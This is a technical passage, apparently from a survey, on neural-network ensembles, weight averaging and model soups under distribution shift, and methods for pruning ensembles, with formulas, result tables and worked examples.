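Averaging more networks kept helping when there were many shortcuts, and each network learned a different subset of them. When there was only one shortcut, all the networks learned it, and averaging sixteen did no better than using one. Lin and colleagues compare this failure to that of weight averaging under concept shift in experiments by Ramé and colleagues. Averaging members that differ only by chance can dilute many minor shortcuts, but countering a single dominant one requires a method that makes at least one member ignore it.

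### Digits on photographic backgrounds

Random starts may still help with a single kind of shortcut if it is hard enough to learn. The evidence is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026). Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs from CIFAR-10. In training, each digit had its own set of $N$ backgrounds, so a network could classify every image by memorising which photographs went with which digit. A larger $N$ made this harder. At test, the same photographs appeared behind different digits.

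The networks were small, with about 62,000 parameters, and trained with squared error. With eight backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight raised target accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, a gain of 17.1 points with a wide 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 26.8 points. The share of predictions that matched the background's old digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four backgrounds, accuracy rose only 4.6 points, from 37.5% to 42.1%. With fewer than four, nearly all predictions followed the background regardless of ensemble size. With 32 or more, a single network already exceeded 91%, which left little to gain.

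Hidayat suggests that ensembles help when a network can learn the shortcut but does not learn it consistently across training runs. Some members then rely more on the digit and others on the background, and errors caused by different memorised backgrounds can cancel. The thesis does not measure which features each member uses, so this explanation is an interpretation.

When the test used photographs that had never appeared in training, the peak moved to four backgrounds per digit, with a gain of 21.9 points. This test removes the misleading cue but also introduces unfamiliar backgrounds, so it measures reliance on the shortcut less directly.

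The training loss mattered even more. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the largest gain was 5.3 points, at sixteen backgrounds. With eight backgrounds, the published differences imply about 38% for one network and 37% for eight networks, so the 17.1-point gain seen with squared error disappears. The squared-error result is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary deep ensemble would perform.

Larger networks were better at memorising backgrounds. With eight backgrounds per digit, single networks of about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters scored only 13.0% and 26.6% on the target. With sixteen, however, one larger network beat a pair of smaller ones with nearly the same total number of parameters by 25.4 points. The interval is again wide (7.4 to 42.5 points), and Hidayat excluded runs that failed to fit the source data, including 6 of 20 for the smaller network. Greater capacity can evidently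 help or hurt here, depending on the network and the number of backgrounds.

The 17.1-point gain is over the average member, and the thesis does not report the best member's accuracy. It reports results for random subsets of two and four members from each ensemble of eight. The subsets' accuracy varied most at intermediate numbers of backgrounds, where ensembling also helped most, so the choice of members to keep mattered most there.

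## Averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned models

Averaging the predictions of twenty networks takes twenty times as much computation as running one. Weight averaging avoids the extra computation by averaging the networks' parameters instead and predicting with the single resulting network. WiSE-FT does this with a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, and the same method can combine many networks of one architecture if their parameters are close enough together.

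A toy network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$ shows why closeness matters. The table gives its outputs for $x = 1$.

| Parameters of the two networks | Average of their outputs | Output with averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) | 0.99 | 1 |
| (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | 0.96 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the networks are twice as far apart as in the first, and the discrepancy is four times as large. In the third row, averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function gives a network that always outputs zero.

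The same reasoning applies to real networks. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, and let $\Delta_m = \theta_m - \bar\theta$. If the output changes smoothly with the parameters, then

$$f(x,\theta_m) = f(x,\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x,\bar\theta)^{\top}\Delta_m + O(\|\Delta_m\|^2).$$

The deviations $\Delta_m$ sum to zero, so averaging over the networks removes the middle term. The averaged prediction therefore differs from the prediction of the averaged network by only $O(\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance of any network from the average.

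Starting from the same weights does not always keep networks close enough to average. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding by Frankle and colleagues that averaging the weights of two networks trained on ImageNet from the same random weights, but with different data orders, did no better than random guessing. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, however, tend to settle in one low-error region and can usually be averaged.

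### Diverse Weight Averaging

Earlier methods for unseen domains averaged checkpoints saved along a single training run. These checkpoints share their hyperparameters and data order, so they make similar predictions. Ramé and colleagues designed Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) to combine more varied networks:

1. Start from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new classification layer whose starting weights are the same in every run.
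2. Draw hyperparameters from a narrow range, such as a learning rate of 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and fine-tune the network on the source data.
3. Repeat this in separate runs, keeping the checkpoint from each run that scores best on held-out source data.
4. Average the weights of all these networks, or of a greedily selected subset.

The expected squared error of the averaged network has four terms:

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance} + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

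The first three terms sum to the expected error of an ensemble of $M$ like members. The fourth, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, comes from averaging weights instead of predictions, and $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected value of $\Delta^2$. An ensemble of like members never has a higher expected squared error than one member, so only the locality term can make the averaged network worse than its average member. More diverse training lowers the covariance but tends to move the networks' weights further apart, which increases the locality term.

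### How the two kinds of shift enter the error

Let $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ be the correct outputs under the source and target distributions, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction over possible training runs. Ramé and colleagues assume that labels contain no noise and that $\bar f$ is very close to $f_S$ on source inputs. The squared bias on the target is then approximately

$$\int_{\text{shared inputs}} (f_T - f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{new inputs}} (f_T - \bar f)^2\,p_T\,dx,$$

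where $p_T$ is the density of target inputs. The first integral is concept shift. Well-trained networks all give the source's answer to these inputs, and averaging does not reduce an error they share. The second integral covers inputs that never occur in the source, where the source labels do not determine the right answer.

The result for covariate shift needs stronger assumptions. Ramé and colleagues treat the network as so wide that it behaves like a Gaussian process, with a kernel $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. They also assume that every training input has the same similarity $\lambda$ to itself and almost none to the others. The variance at a test input is then

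$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Suppose that $\lambda$ and $K(x,x)$ are both 1. A test input with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training inputs, and none to the rest, has a variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.39. If the similarities fall to 0.2 and 0.1, the variance rises to 0.95. Averaged over a target set, the variance grows with a measure of the distance between the source and target inputs.

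The full formula also contains two terms that depend only on the target set, so it shows that variance falls as the source data move closer to a fixed target, but not that a more distant target always has a higher variance. Ramé and colleagues assume that training images of the same class don't resemble one another. Real ones do, and they only sketch how to relax the assumption. Equating the Gaussian process's variance with the spread between training runs is also questionable, because in theory an extremely wide network trained to convergence from fixed starting weights reaches nearly the same function each time.

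A more practical gap is that the result covers variance but not covariance, which can also rise and cancel the extra gain. The theory gives good reason to expect little from averaging similarly trained networks under concept shift. Under covariate shift, it makes a gain plausible but not certain.

### Separate runs and unseen domains

Ramé and colleagues first tested these ideas on Office-Home, training on clip art, product images and photographs and using artworks as the target. They measured diversity as the number of errors that two networks did not share divided by the number that they did. As this ratio increased, so did the averaged network's gain in accuracy over the mean of its members. With nine networks, the fitted slope was 0.297 per unit of diversity. The slope was smaller with fewer networks, consistent with the factor $(M-1)/M$.

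Networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run, and averaging the weights of the separate networks worked better. A single network scored 62.9% on the artworks. Averaging checkpoints from one run raised this to 65.0%, averaging networks from 20 separate runs raised it to 67.3%, and averaging networks from 60 runs raised it to 67.7%.

DomainBed, a benchmark for performance on unseen domains, applies this kind of test to five image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. The table gives mean target accuracy from experiments in which Ramé and colleagues trained only the new classification layer before starting the separate runs.

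| Dataset | One network | Weights, one run | Predictions, 20 runs | Weights, 20 runs | Weights, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| VLCS | 78.1% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Office-Home | 69.4% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4% | 51.4% | 50.8% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
| DomainNet | 44.3% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 65.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 68.0% |

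The single network is the one of the 20 with the best source validation accuracy, so DiWA beats the member a practitioner would have chosen. Another member may have done better on the target. Averaging checkpoints from one run already provides 1.5 of the 2.4 points gained over that network, so most of the gain doesn't require separate runs. The last column also benefits from training on three different splits of the source data. With a randomly initialised classification layer, averaging the weights of 20 networks scored 66.8%, slightly below the 67.1% from averaging their predictions, because a few bad runs lowered the accuracy of the averaged weights on two datasets.

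Differences between these domains are mainly covariate shift. In ColoredMNIST, by contrast, a digit's colour usually matches its label in the source but does so only 10% of the time in the target. One network scored 10.3% on the target and averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 10.6%, about what colour alone would give. Averaging their predictions gave 9.9%. When Ramé and colleagues used target data to select a single network, its accuracy rose to 21.5%, while the uniform weight average stayed at 10.6%. Methods designed to ignore unstable features reached almost 59% with the same access to target data.

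An older explanation of why weight averaging works is that it moves a network into a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) still describes this as the common intuition. Ramé and colleagues tested it with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches directly for flat regions. On the Office-Home artworks, this method found regions about as flat as averaging along one run did, but its accuracy was only 63.5%, compared with 65.0% for averaging. Using it to train DiWA's 20 networks lowered the averaged network's accuracy from 67.3% to 66.7%. It also made checkpoints within a run less diverse, so flatness alone does not explain the gain.

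### When networks are too far apart

More diversity helps weight averaging only while the networks stay close enough to average. Ramé and colleagues relaxed DiWA's two restrictions one at a time, again with 20 networks and the artworks as the target.

| Classification layer's starting weights | Hyperparameter range | Averaged weights | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3% | 66.1% |
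| Different | Mild | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Different starting weights made the predictions more diverse, which improved the ensemble but harmed the averaged network. The gap was wider with 60 networks, at 68.5% for averaged predictions and 65.9% for averaged weights. The ensemble also beat the 67.7% that weight averaging reached with 60 networks that had the same starting weights, but it needed sixty times as much computation per prediction. Extreme hyperparameters, with learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, produced weaker networks, which also harmed the ensemble, though much less than the averaged network.

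Some sources of diversity keep the weights close enough to average. Combining 20 networks trained with three different objectives raised the averaged network's accuracy from 67.3% to 68.4%, compared with 67.8% for the best single objective. Model Ratatouille, a later method by Ramé and others, starts each fine-tuning run from a network already fine-tuned on a different auxiliary task. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this also improves out-of-distribution generalisation.

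### Model soups

Wortsman and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and called the averaged network a model soup. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Their greedy soup starts with the network that has the highest validation accuracy and adds the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall. It kept five of the 72 networks. The last column is mean accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet.

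| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best network on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best network on ImageNet | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Averaged weights, uniform | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Averaged weights, greedy | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Averaged predictions, uniform | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Averaged predictions, greedy | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The two best networks differ in accuracy by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted sets, so source accuracy is a poor guide to which network to keep. Greedy selection on source data improved both weight averaging and prediction averaging on ImageNet but made both worse under shift. Averaging weights was more accurate than averaging predictions on the shifted sets, but less accurate on ImageNet.

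ViT-G, a larger model pretrained on about three billion images, allows a strict comparison with the best individual network, which could be identified only with target labels. That network averaged 84.68% on the shifted sets. A greedy soup of 14 of the 58 networks averaged 85.02%, while an ensemble built by greedy selection scored 84.33%.

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for when weight averaging should beat prediction averaging. For two equally weighted networks,

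$$\text{soup loss} - \text{ensemble loss} \approx \tfrac18\,(V - C).$$

Here the loss is cross-entropy and the ensemble averages raw scores. $C$ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two networks, and it is positive when the midpoint lies in a valley. $V$ measures how much the gap between the two networks' scores varies across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability. It is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble, but it is small when the networks are similar or the soup is confident. The approximation agreed well with the measured differences once the highest learning rate was excluded.

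Soups may also do better under shift because averaging brings a network closer to its pretrained weights. If two fine-tuning updates are equally long and at right angles, their average is about 0.71 times as long as either one. WiSE-FT also works by shortening an update, but Wortsman and colleagues report larger improvements from averaging many runs, so shortening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

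Soups lack the calibration benefit of ensembles. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, averaging the predictions improved calibration, but averaging the weights did not.

### Complementary or conflicting updates

Researchers disagree about whether more varied updates make better soups. Wortsman and colleagues found that a merged pair gained more over its average member when the angle between its two updates was closer to 90 degrees. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite after merging all 2,415 pairs from 70 of the same CLIP networks. Many merged networks did worse than their better member on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and the pairs that improved on both had well-aligned updates.

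The two studies use different baselines, the average member and the better one, and they also merge the networks differently. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used Model Stock, which multiplies each layer's average update by

$$\frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two updates. At 60 degrees the factor is 0.67, and at 90 degrees it is zero, which restores the pretrained weights. Model Stock therefore discards much of what poorly aligned networks have learned, so their poor results say little about plain averaging.

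In a second, more direct experiment, they built a soup by adding a network only if its update was similar enough to those already included. The
 result was about as accurate as a greedy soup chosen with labelled validation data. Pruning usually does the opposite and removes similar members. But Wortsman and colleagues note that networks trained with high learning rates are both less accurate and further from the pretrained weights, so a similarity filter may work mainly by excluding weak networks.

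Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also change the relative strength of the dominant and minor directions in a single fine-tuned network's update. They report that this performs as well as or better than methods that merge several networks. If so, part of a soup's benefit does not depend on differences among its members.

Networks trained on different domains can conflict even more. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each domain and tested the merged network on a domain that none of the copies had seen. The smallest CLIP model averaged 55.6% over eight datasets without fine-tuning, and adding all the updates together reduced this to 42.5%. Their method, SCORE, expresses the updates in a shared set of directions and removes unusually strong interactions between them. It reached 65.7%, compared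 with 64.6% for an ensemble that averaged the networks' raw scores. On two larger CLIP models, SCORE beat the ensemble by 1.9 and 1.2 points. On the smallest model, however, the ensemble beat five of the seven other merging methods, so merging does not reliably beat averaging predictions.

The pretrained network is itself a hard baseline to beat. *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better* (2025) tested merged networks on 13 datasets outside their training domains. Plain weight averaging scored 68.2% on average, compared with 65.6% for the individual fine-tuned networks and 67.8% for the pretrained network. Most of the gain over the fine-tuned networks therefore came from recovering accuracy that fine-tuning had lost.

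### A larger network instead

The DomainBed experiments do not compare DiWA with a larger single network, but the results of Chaves and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Without any fine-tuning, the largest of their three CLIP models beat merged fine-tuned copies of the smallest on five of six natural-image datasets. On DomainNet it scored 66.3%, compared with 58.7% for the merged copies. The merged copies did much better than the largest model on medical images, where CLIP performs poorly before fine-tuning. On skin lesions they scored 50.1%, compared with 19.8%.

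Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare a wider model with an ensemble under covariate shift. Their ensemble averages the predictions of regression models, each of which uses $m$ random features and fits its noisy training examples exactly. The shift adds an independent random disturbance to each $p$-dimensional input. As the training set grows, a single model's source error falls to the minimum that the label noise allows, while its worst-case target error stays above that minimum by a constant amount. The shift amplifies the effect of fitting the noise, which does little harm on source inputs.

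Widening the model reduces this extra target error, and so does combining several models. For $K$ members, the relative reduction is at least

$$C\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)\frac{\sigma^2\,p/m}{G+\sigma^2(1+t+p/m)},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $G$ measures how steep the true function is, and $t$ is the share of input variance in the weaker directions. If $\sigma^2$, $G$ and $t$ all equal 1, the fraction is 0.25 when $m = p$ but only 0.03 when $m = 10p$. As the models become very wide, the gain from ensembling disappears.

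Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 40 training examples and 40 input dimensions. Averaging two models lowered the target error, but by very little once each model was wide enough. The result agrees with Dern and colleagues' proof about infinite ensembles of such models and has the same limitation, since random features stay fixed during training.

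## Pruning when test data match training data

Greedy selection on source data made model soups more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on its shifted versions. The classic argument for pruning relies on tests like the ImageNet one, where members are chosen and evaluated on data from the same distribution. In such tests, pruning often shrinks an ensemble to a fraction of its size while keeping most of its accuracy, and sometimes makes it more accurate.

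### Pruning boosted trees

Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, mainly wanted to save memory. They mention an English text-to-speech ensemble that took up more memory than the dictionary it had learned from.

Their own ensembles came from AdaBoost, which trains decision trees one after another. Each new tree concentrates on the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and the trees then take a weighted vote. Margineantu and Dietterich tried five ways of choosing a smaller set of trees:

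- early stopping, which keeps the trees that AdaBoost built first
- KL-divergence pruning, which favours trees whose training examples had very different weights
- kappa pruning, which keeps the pairs of trees that agree least
- convex hull pruning, which plots every pair's agreement against its error and keeps the trees on the outer edge of the plot
- reduce-error pruning, which searches for the trees that together make the fewest errors on held-out data

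Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Suppose two classifiers agree on 85% of patients. If each labels half the patients ill, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.70. If each labels only 10% ill, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.17.

Kappa pruning and reduce-error pruning did best on average over ten data sets, whatever the size of the pruned ensemble. Kappa pruning beat the full ensemble on seven data sets and reduce-error pruning on four. These counts probably overstate the benefit of pruning. They seem to include any data set where at least one of several sizes beat the full ensemble on the test data, but a user has to choose the size in advance. Heavy reduce-error pruning caused substantial losses on five data sets.

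Margineantu and Dietterich suggest that pruning can help because AdaBoost sometimes overfits. But early stopping did badly on every data set except one, so the harmful trees were not simply the last ones.

### When dropping a member lowers the error

Zhou, Wu and Tang (2002), in *Ensembling Neural Networks*, argue that many members can be better than all of them, and they derive the exact condition for squared error. Let $C_{ij}$ be the expected product of the errors of members $i$ and $j$, so that $C_{ii}$ is member $i$'s own expected squared error. The error of an equally weighted ensemble of $N$ members is the average of their errors. Squaring that average gives

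$$E = \frac{S}{N^2}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}.$$

Dropping member $k$ takes away its own term and two copies of each of its cross terms:

$$E' = \frac{S - R_k}{(N-1)^2}, \qquad R_k = 2\sum_{i\neq k} C_{ik} + C_{kk}.$$

The smaller ensemble is at least as good when $E' \le E$, which means that $N^2(S-R_k) \le (N-1)^2 S$. Since $N^2-(N-1)^2 = 2N-1$, this rearranges to

$$N^2 R_k \;\ge\; (2N-1)\,S.$$

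If every member has the same error $e$ and every pair has the same cross term $c$, the condition reduces to $c \ge e$, which holds only if the members make identical errors. Dropping a member in this case therefore never lowers the ensemble's error. Pruning can lower it only if some members are worse than others or overlap more with the rest.

Suppose that on source data three members have errors of 1, 1 and 4, and every cross term is 0.5. Then $S$ is 9 and the full ensemble's error is 1. For the third member, $R_3$ is 2 + 4 = 6. The condition holds because 9 × 6 = 54 is more than 5 × 9 = 45, and dropping this member lowers the error to 0.75.

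Now suppose that the first two members rely on the same shortcut, which fails on the target data. Each has an error of 3 on that data, and the cross term between them is also 3. The third member, which doesn't use the shortcut, has an error of 1, and its cross terms are still 0.5.

| Expected squared error | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Best member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
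| All three members | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Without the third member | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Without the first member | 1.50 | 1.25 |

Pruning on source data removes the only member that works on the target, and the target error nearly doubles. The rule still holds. Given the target values, it would keep the third member (27 is less than 75) and drop the first (90 is more than 75). The values estimated from source data are wrong for the target, and collecting more source data would only make those estimates more precise. The best choice on the target would be the third member alone, which was the worst on the source.

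Zhou and colleagues derive a similar rule for majority votes between two classes. Dropping one member can change the result only on items where the vote is tied or the member's side wins by a single vote. Dropping it does no harm if it is wrong on those items at least as often as it is right. The rule doesn't depend on the member's overall accuracy, so a weak member may be worth keeping if it is usually right in close votes.

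### Many networks or all of them

In theory, the matrix of $C_{ij}$ values also gives the best weight for each member. Zhou and colleagues found that this rarely works in practice, because some networks are so similar that the calculation becomes unstable or impossible. Their method, GASEN, instead searches for good weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights and repeatedly varies and recombines those with the lowest validation error. GASEN then keeps the networks whose final weight exceeds a threshold and combines them with equal weights.

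The tests of GASEN used ten artificial regression problems and ten real or standard classification problems. Each pool had 20 networks with five hidden units each, trained on random resamples of the data. The threshold was 0.05, the average weight in each pool. The table compares GASEN with two variants. Each score is the error divided by that of a typical single network, so lower is better.

| | Regression | Classification |
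|---|---|---|
| Selected networks, equal weights (GASEN) | 0.337 | 0.706 |
| Selected networks, evolved weights | 0.337 | 0.806 |
| All 20 networks, evolved weights | 0.336 | 0.707 |
| Average number of networks selected | 3.71 | 7.10 |

GASEN significantly outperformed both boosting and bagging, which gave all 20 networks equal weight, on seven of the regression problems and five of the classification problems. But keeping all 20 networks with their evolved weights did just as well, so the accuracy gain came from reducing the influence of poor networks. Removing them altogether mainly saved computation. Similarly, in the three-member example, giving the third member a weight of 1/15 and the others 7/15 each yields a source error of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.75 from dropping it.

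The regression average combines very different results. GASEN's relative error was below 0.04 on five problems but above 0.97 on two others, where it barely improved on a single network. On one problem, GASEN kept between two and three networks on average and had a relative error of 0.001. Averaging two or three equally good networks with independent errors would only reduce the error to a half or a third. The selected networks must therefore have been far better than the typical one, and the best of them might have done nearly as well alone.

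This would also explain why Zhou and colleagues found that GASEN lowered bias as well as variance, since choosing better members can reduce bias, while averaging similar members leaves it unchanged. Their main comparisons do not include the best network in the pool or a larger single network. The larger network would have been an important comparison because each network in the pool had only five hidden units.

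### Ranking, clustering and optimisation

The rule for squared error checks one removal at a time, but reaching the best subset may require several changes at once. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Pruning based on Objection Maximization with a General Distributed Framework*, note that the best subset is hard even to approximate and that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large pool. Practical methods therefore rank the members, cluster them or search for a subset that optimises some objective.

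Ranking methods, such as kappa pruning, can use accuracy, diversity or both. They are fast, but if they score each member independently, two copies of the best member will take the top two places even though the second adds nothing to the ensemble.

Clustering methods deal with this redundancy directly. Fu (2005), for example, uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neural networks by their outputs. Grouping alone doesn't show whether an unusual member is valuable or just wrong, so these methods still need a measure of quality.

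GASEN is an optimisation method. Bian and colleagues propose another, with an objective that adds up a score for every pair of members:

$$\lambda\,\text{VI}(h_i,h_j) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{MI}(h_i,y)+\text{MI}(h_j,y)}{2}.$$

MI measures how much a member's predictions reveal about the labels $y$. VI measures how little two members' predictions reveal about each other, from 0 for identical members to 1 for independent ones. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between diversity and accuracy.

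Their algorithm repeatedly adds the member that most increases this total until the ensemble reaches the required size. The resulting total is always at least half that of the best possible subset of the same size. This guarantee doesn't apply to accuracy, which the total only approximates. For very large pools, they split the members among several computers, prune each group, and then combine the remaining members and prune again.

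### Greedy selection and its overfitting

*Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2004) applied greedy selection to much more varied pools, using libraries of thousands of models built by running different learning algorithms with many settings. The method starts with a small or empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the model that most improves performance on validation data.

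The objective can be any measure the user cares about, such as accuracy, cross-entropy or how well the ensemble ranks positive cases above negative ones. Caruana and colleagues report a benefit in experiments on seven problems with ten performance measures. Selection matters more in such a library than in a pool of similar networks, because many of its models will be poor and a uniform ensemble would include them all.

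*Pruning and Dynamic Scheduling of Cost-Sensitive Ensembles* reports that a greedy selection method could safely remove more than 90% of an ensemble's members in problems where some errors are worse than others.

However, testing many combinations on the same validation data makes it likely that one will look good by luck. Suppose 100 candidate ensembles all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each is scored on 1,000 validation items, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would be about 92.4% on average. Real candidates share members and validation items, so their scores are correlated and the highest is inflated less. But a library of thousands of models offers far more than 100 combinations. Validation performance can therefore keep rising as the library grows while test performance peaks and then falls.

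Caruana and colleagues use three safeguards. Their method can choose a model more than once, so a model chosen three times in ten steps has a weight of 0.3. This lets the method give a good model more weight when adding any unused model would make the ensemble worse. The method can also start with several of the best individual models, which leaves fewer early choices to chance. Finally, it can repeat the selection on random subsets of the library and average the resulting ensembles.

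In *Margin Distribution and Structural Diversity Guided Ensemble Pruning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the selection into two stages. One improves the members' structural diversity and the margins by which the ensemble votes for the right class, and the other minimises validation error. Their analysis links the gap between expected and actual performance to how validation errors are distributed over all possible combinations of members. They report that their method was more accurate than existing pruning methods in tests on ensembles of trees.

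More validation data also reduces this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't help with distribution shift. In the three-member example, we knew the source errors exactly, and pruning still made the wrong choice for the target.

### How well diversity predicts accuracy

Many pruning methods reward diversity to try to make the ensemble more accurate. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested whether diversity has this effect. They compared ten measures, including the disagreement rate and the double-fault rate, all computed from which members were right or wrong on each item. The table shows the absolute correlations between the measures and the majority vote's gain over the best member.

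| Ensembles | Rank correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Simulated, all members and pairs alike | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Three members, each right on 18 of 30 items, in every possible arrangement | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 ensembles for diagnosing breast cancer | 0.17 to 0.38 |

In the simulations, all members had about the same accuracy and all pairs overlapped about equally, so every measure predicted the gain well. In the second row, accuracy is still equal, but some pairs overlap more than others. In one arrangement, the members' errors were negatively correlated on average, which counts as high diversity, yet the vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each member alone. On eight items, only the third member was right, and the other two outvoted it.

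For the breast cancer ensembles, Kuncheva and Whitaker tried every way of dividing ten measurements of tissue samples among three simple classifiers in groups of 4, 4 and 2 or 4, 3 and 3. The members now differed in both accuracy and overlap. The correlations remained weak, at most 0.47, when they combined the members in other ways. The correlation for the double-fault rate had the opposite sign to the one expected, because ensembles that shared more errors improved slightly more on their best member.

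The gains in this experiment were small, and Kuncheva and Whitaker suggest that the measures may not be able to detect differences this small. But they point out that practical problems are likely to involve differences of this size.

The double-fault rate predicts the vote's accuracy much better than it predicts the vote's gain. For nine bagged neural networks that classified speech sounds, its correlation with accuracy was −0.95. Shipp and Kuncheva found that, out of ten measures, only the double-fault rate and a measure called difficulty correlated reasonably well with the accuracy of majority votes. This is partly because the double-fault rate is itself a measure of error. Two members that are each wrong 5% of the time can't both be wrong on more than 5% of items, however similar they are. A pruning method that minimises double faults therefore selects for accuracy as well as diversity.

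These results are compatible with the success of kappa pruning on boosted trees. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that AdaBoost produces members that vary more, which could strengthen the relation between diversity and accuracy. They conclude that seeking diverse members is sensible in general, but that nobody has found a diversity measure reliable enough to guide the choice of members.

### When diversity helps, and whether pruning does

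Bian and Chen argue that the relation is weak because diversity helps only within certain ranges. For a vote between two classes, they define the diversity on each item as the share of members that are wrong if the vote is right, or the negative of the share that are right if the vote is wrong. Averaged over all items, this equals Brown and Kuncheva's "good" diversity minus their "bad" diversity.

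Bian and Chen predict performance on new data with a bound that depends on the ensemble's smallest margin on any training item. The margin is the share of votes for the right class minus the share for the wrong one. They conclude that greater diversity is most useful in two ranges, both among items the vote gets wrong. More dissent could overturn a vote that is narrowly right.

The practical advice is reasonable, but the proof is weak. The bound applies only to ensembles that classify every training item correctly, but the two favourable ranges concern items that the ensemble misclassifies. The measure also behaves oddly on those items, rising towards zero as fewer members are right.

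Their experiments are more useful because they compare 15 pruning methods with no pruning. Their own method, EPBD, finds the training item on which the ensemble has the smallest margin, keeps an accurate member that classifies it correctly, and repeats. The table gives the average ranks of selected methods, on a scale from 1 (best) to 16, over 16 data sets for bagging and 13 for AdaBoost.

| Method | Bagging | AdaBoost |
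|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 7.47 | 7.62 |
| EPBD | 2.53 | 2.69 |
| Orientation ordering (ranks members by their errors) | 6.00 | 5.35 |
| Early stopping | 10.84 | 8.85 |
| Kappa pruning | 11.03 | 13.15 |

Eleven of the 15 pruning methods ranked below the full ensemble when the ensembles were built with bagging, and ten did with AdaBoost. Kappa pruning ranked last with AdaBoost, although it had been one of the two best methods in Margineantu and Dietterich's experiments. Its earlier success evidently depended on the data or the type of ensemble member.

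EPBD ranked well, but the differences in accuracy were usually small. It was significantly more accurate than the full ensemble on only three data sets with bagging and three with AdaBoost. On the rest, the difference was not significant, so the smaller ensemble still did about as well. With only five test splits per data set, the experiments could easily have missed small differences in either direction.

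Bian and Chen also put 12 other diversity measures into the same pruning algorithm. On a set of satellite images, all 13 versions scored 90.47% or 90.48%, compared with 90.30% for the full ensemble. On house-price data, they ranged from 58.4% to 59.7%, and the full ensemble scored 57.4%. The choice of measure mattered little here, perhaps because every version also selected for accuracy.

### Pruning without changing the predictions

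Some recent methods are designed to preserve the full ensemble's predictions rather than improve on them. *PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) does this while also training new members. An existing pool may contain no small subset that reproduces the full ensemble's predictions, but adding a few well-chosen trees can make one possible.

PACE searches for the smallest set of members whose weighted vote always gives the same class as the original ensemble. Solving this directly is too hard, so PACE first minimises the sum of the weights, which is much easier. The solution shows which examples have the hardest predictions to reproduce, and PACE trains new trees that concentrate on those examples. Once new trees stop helping, it prunes the enlarged pool.

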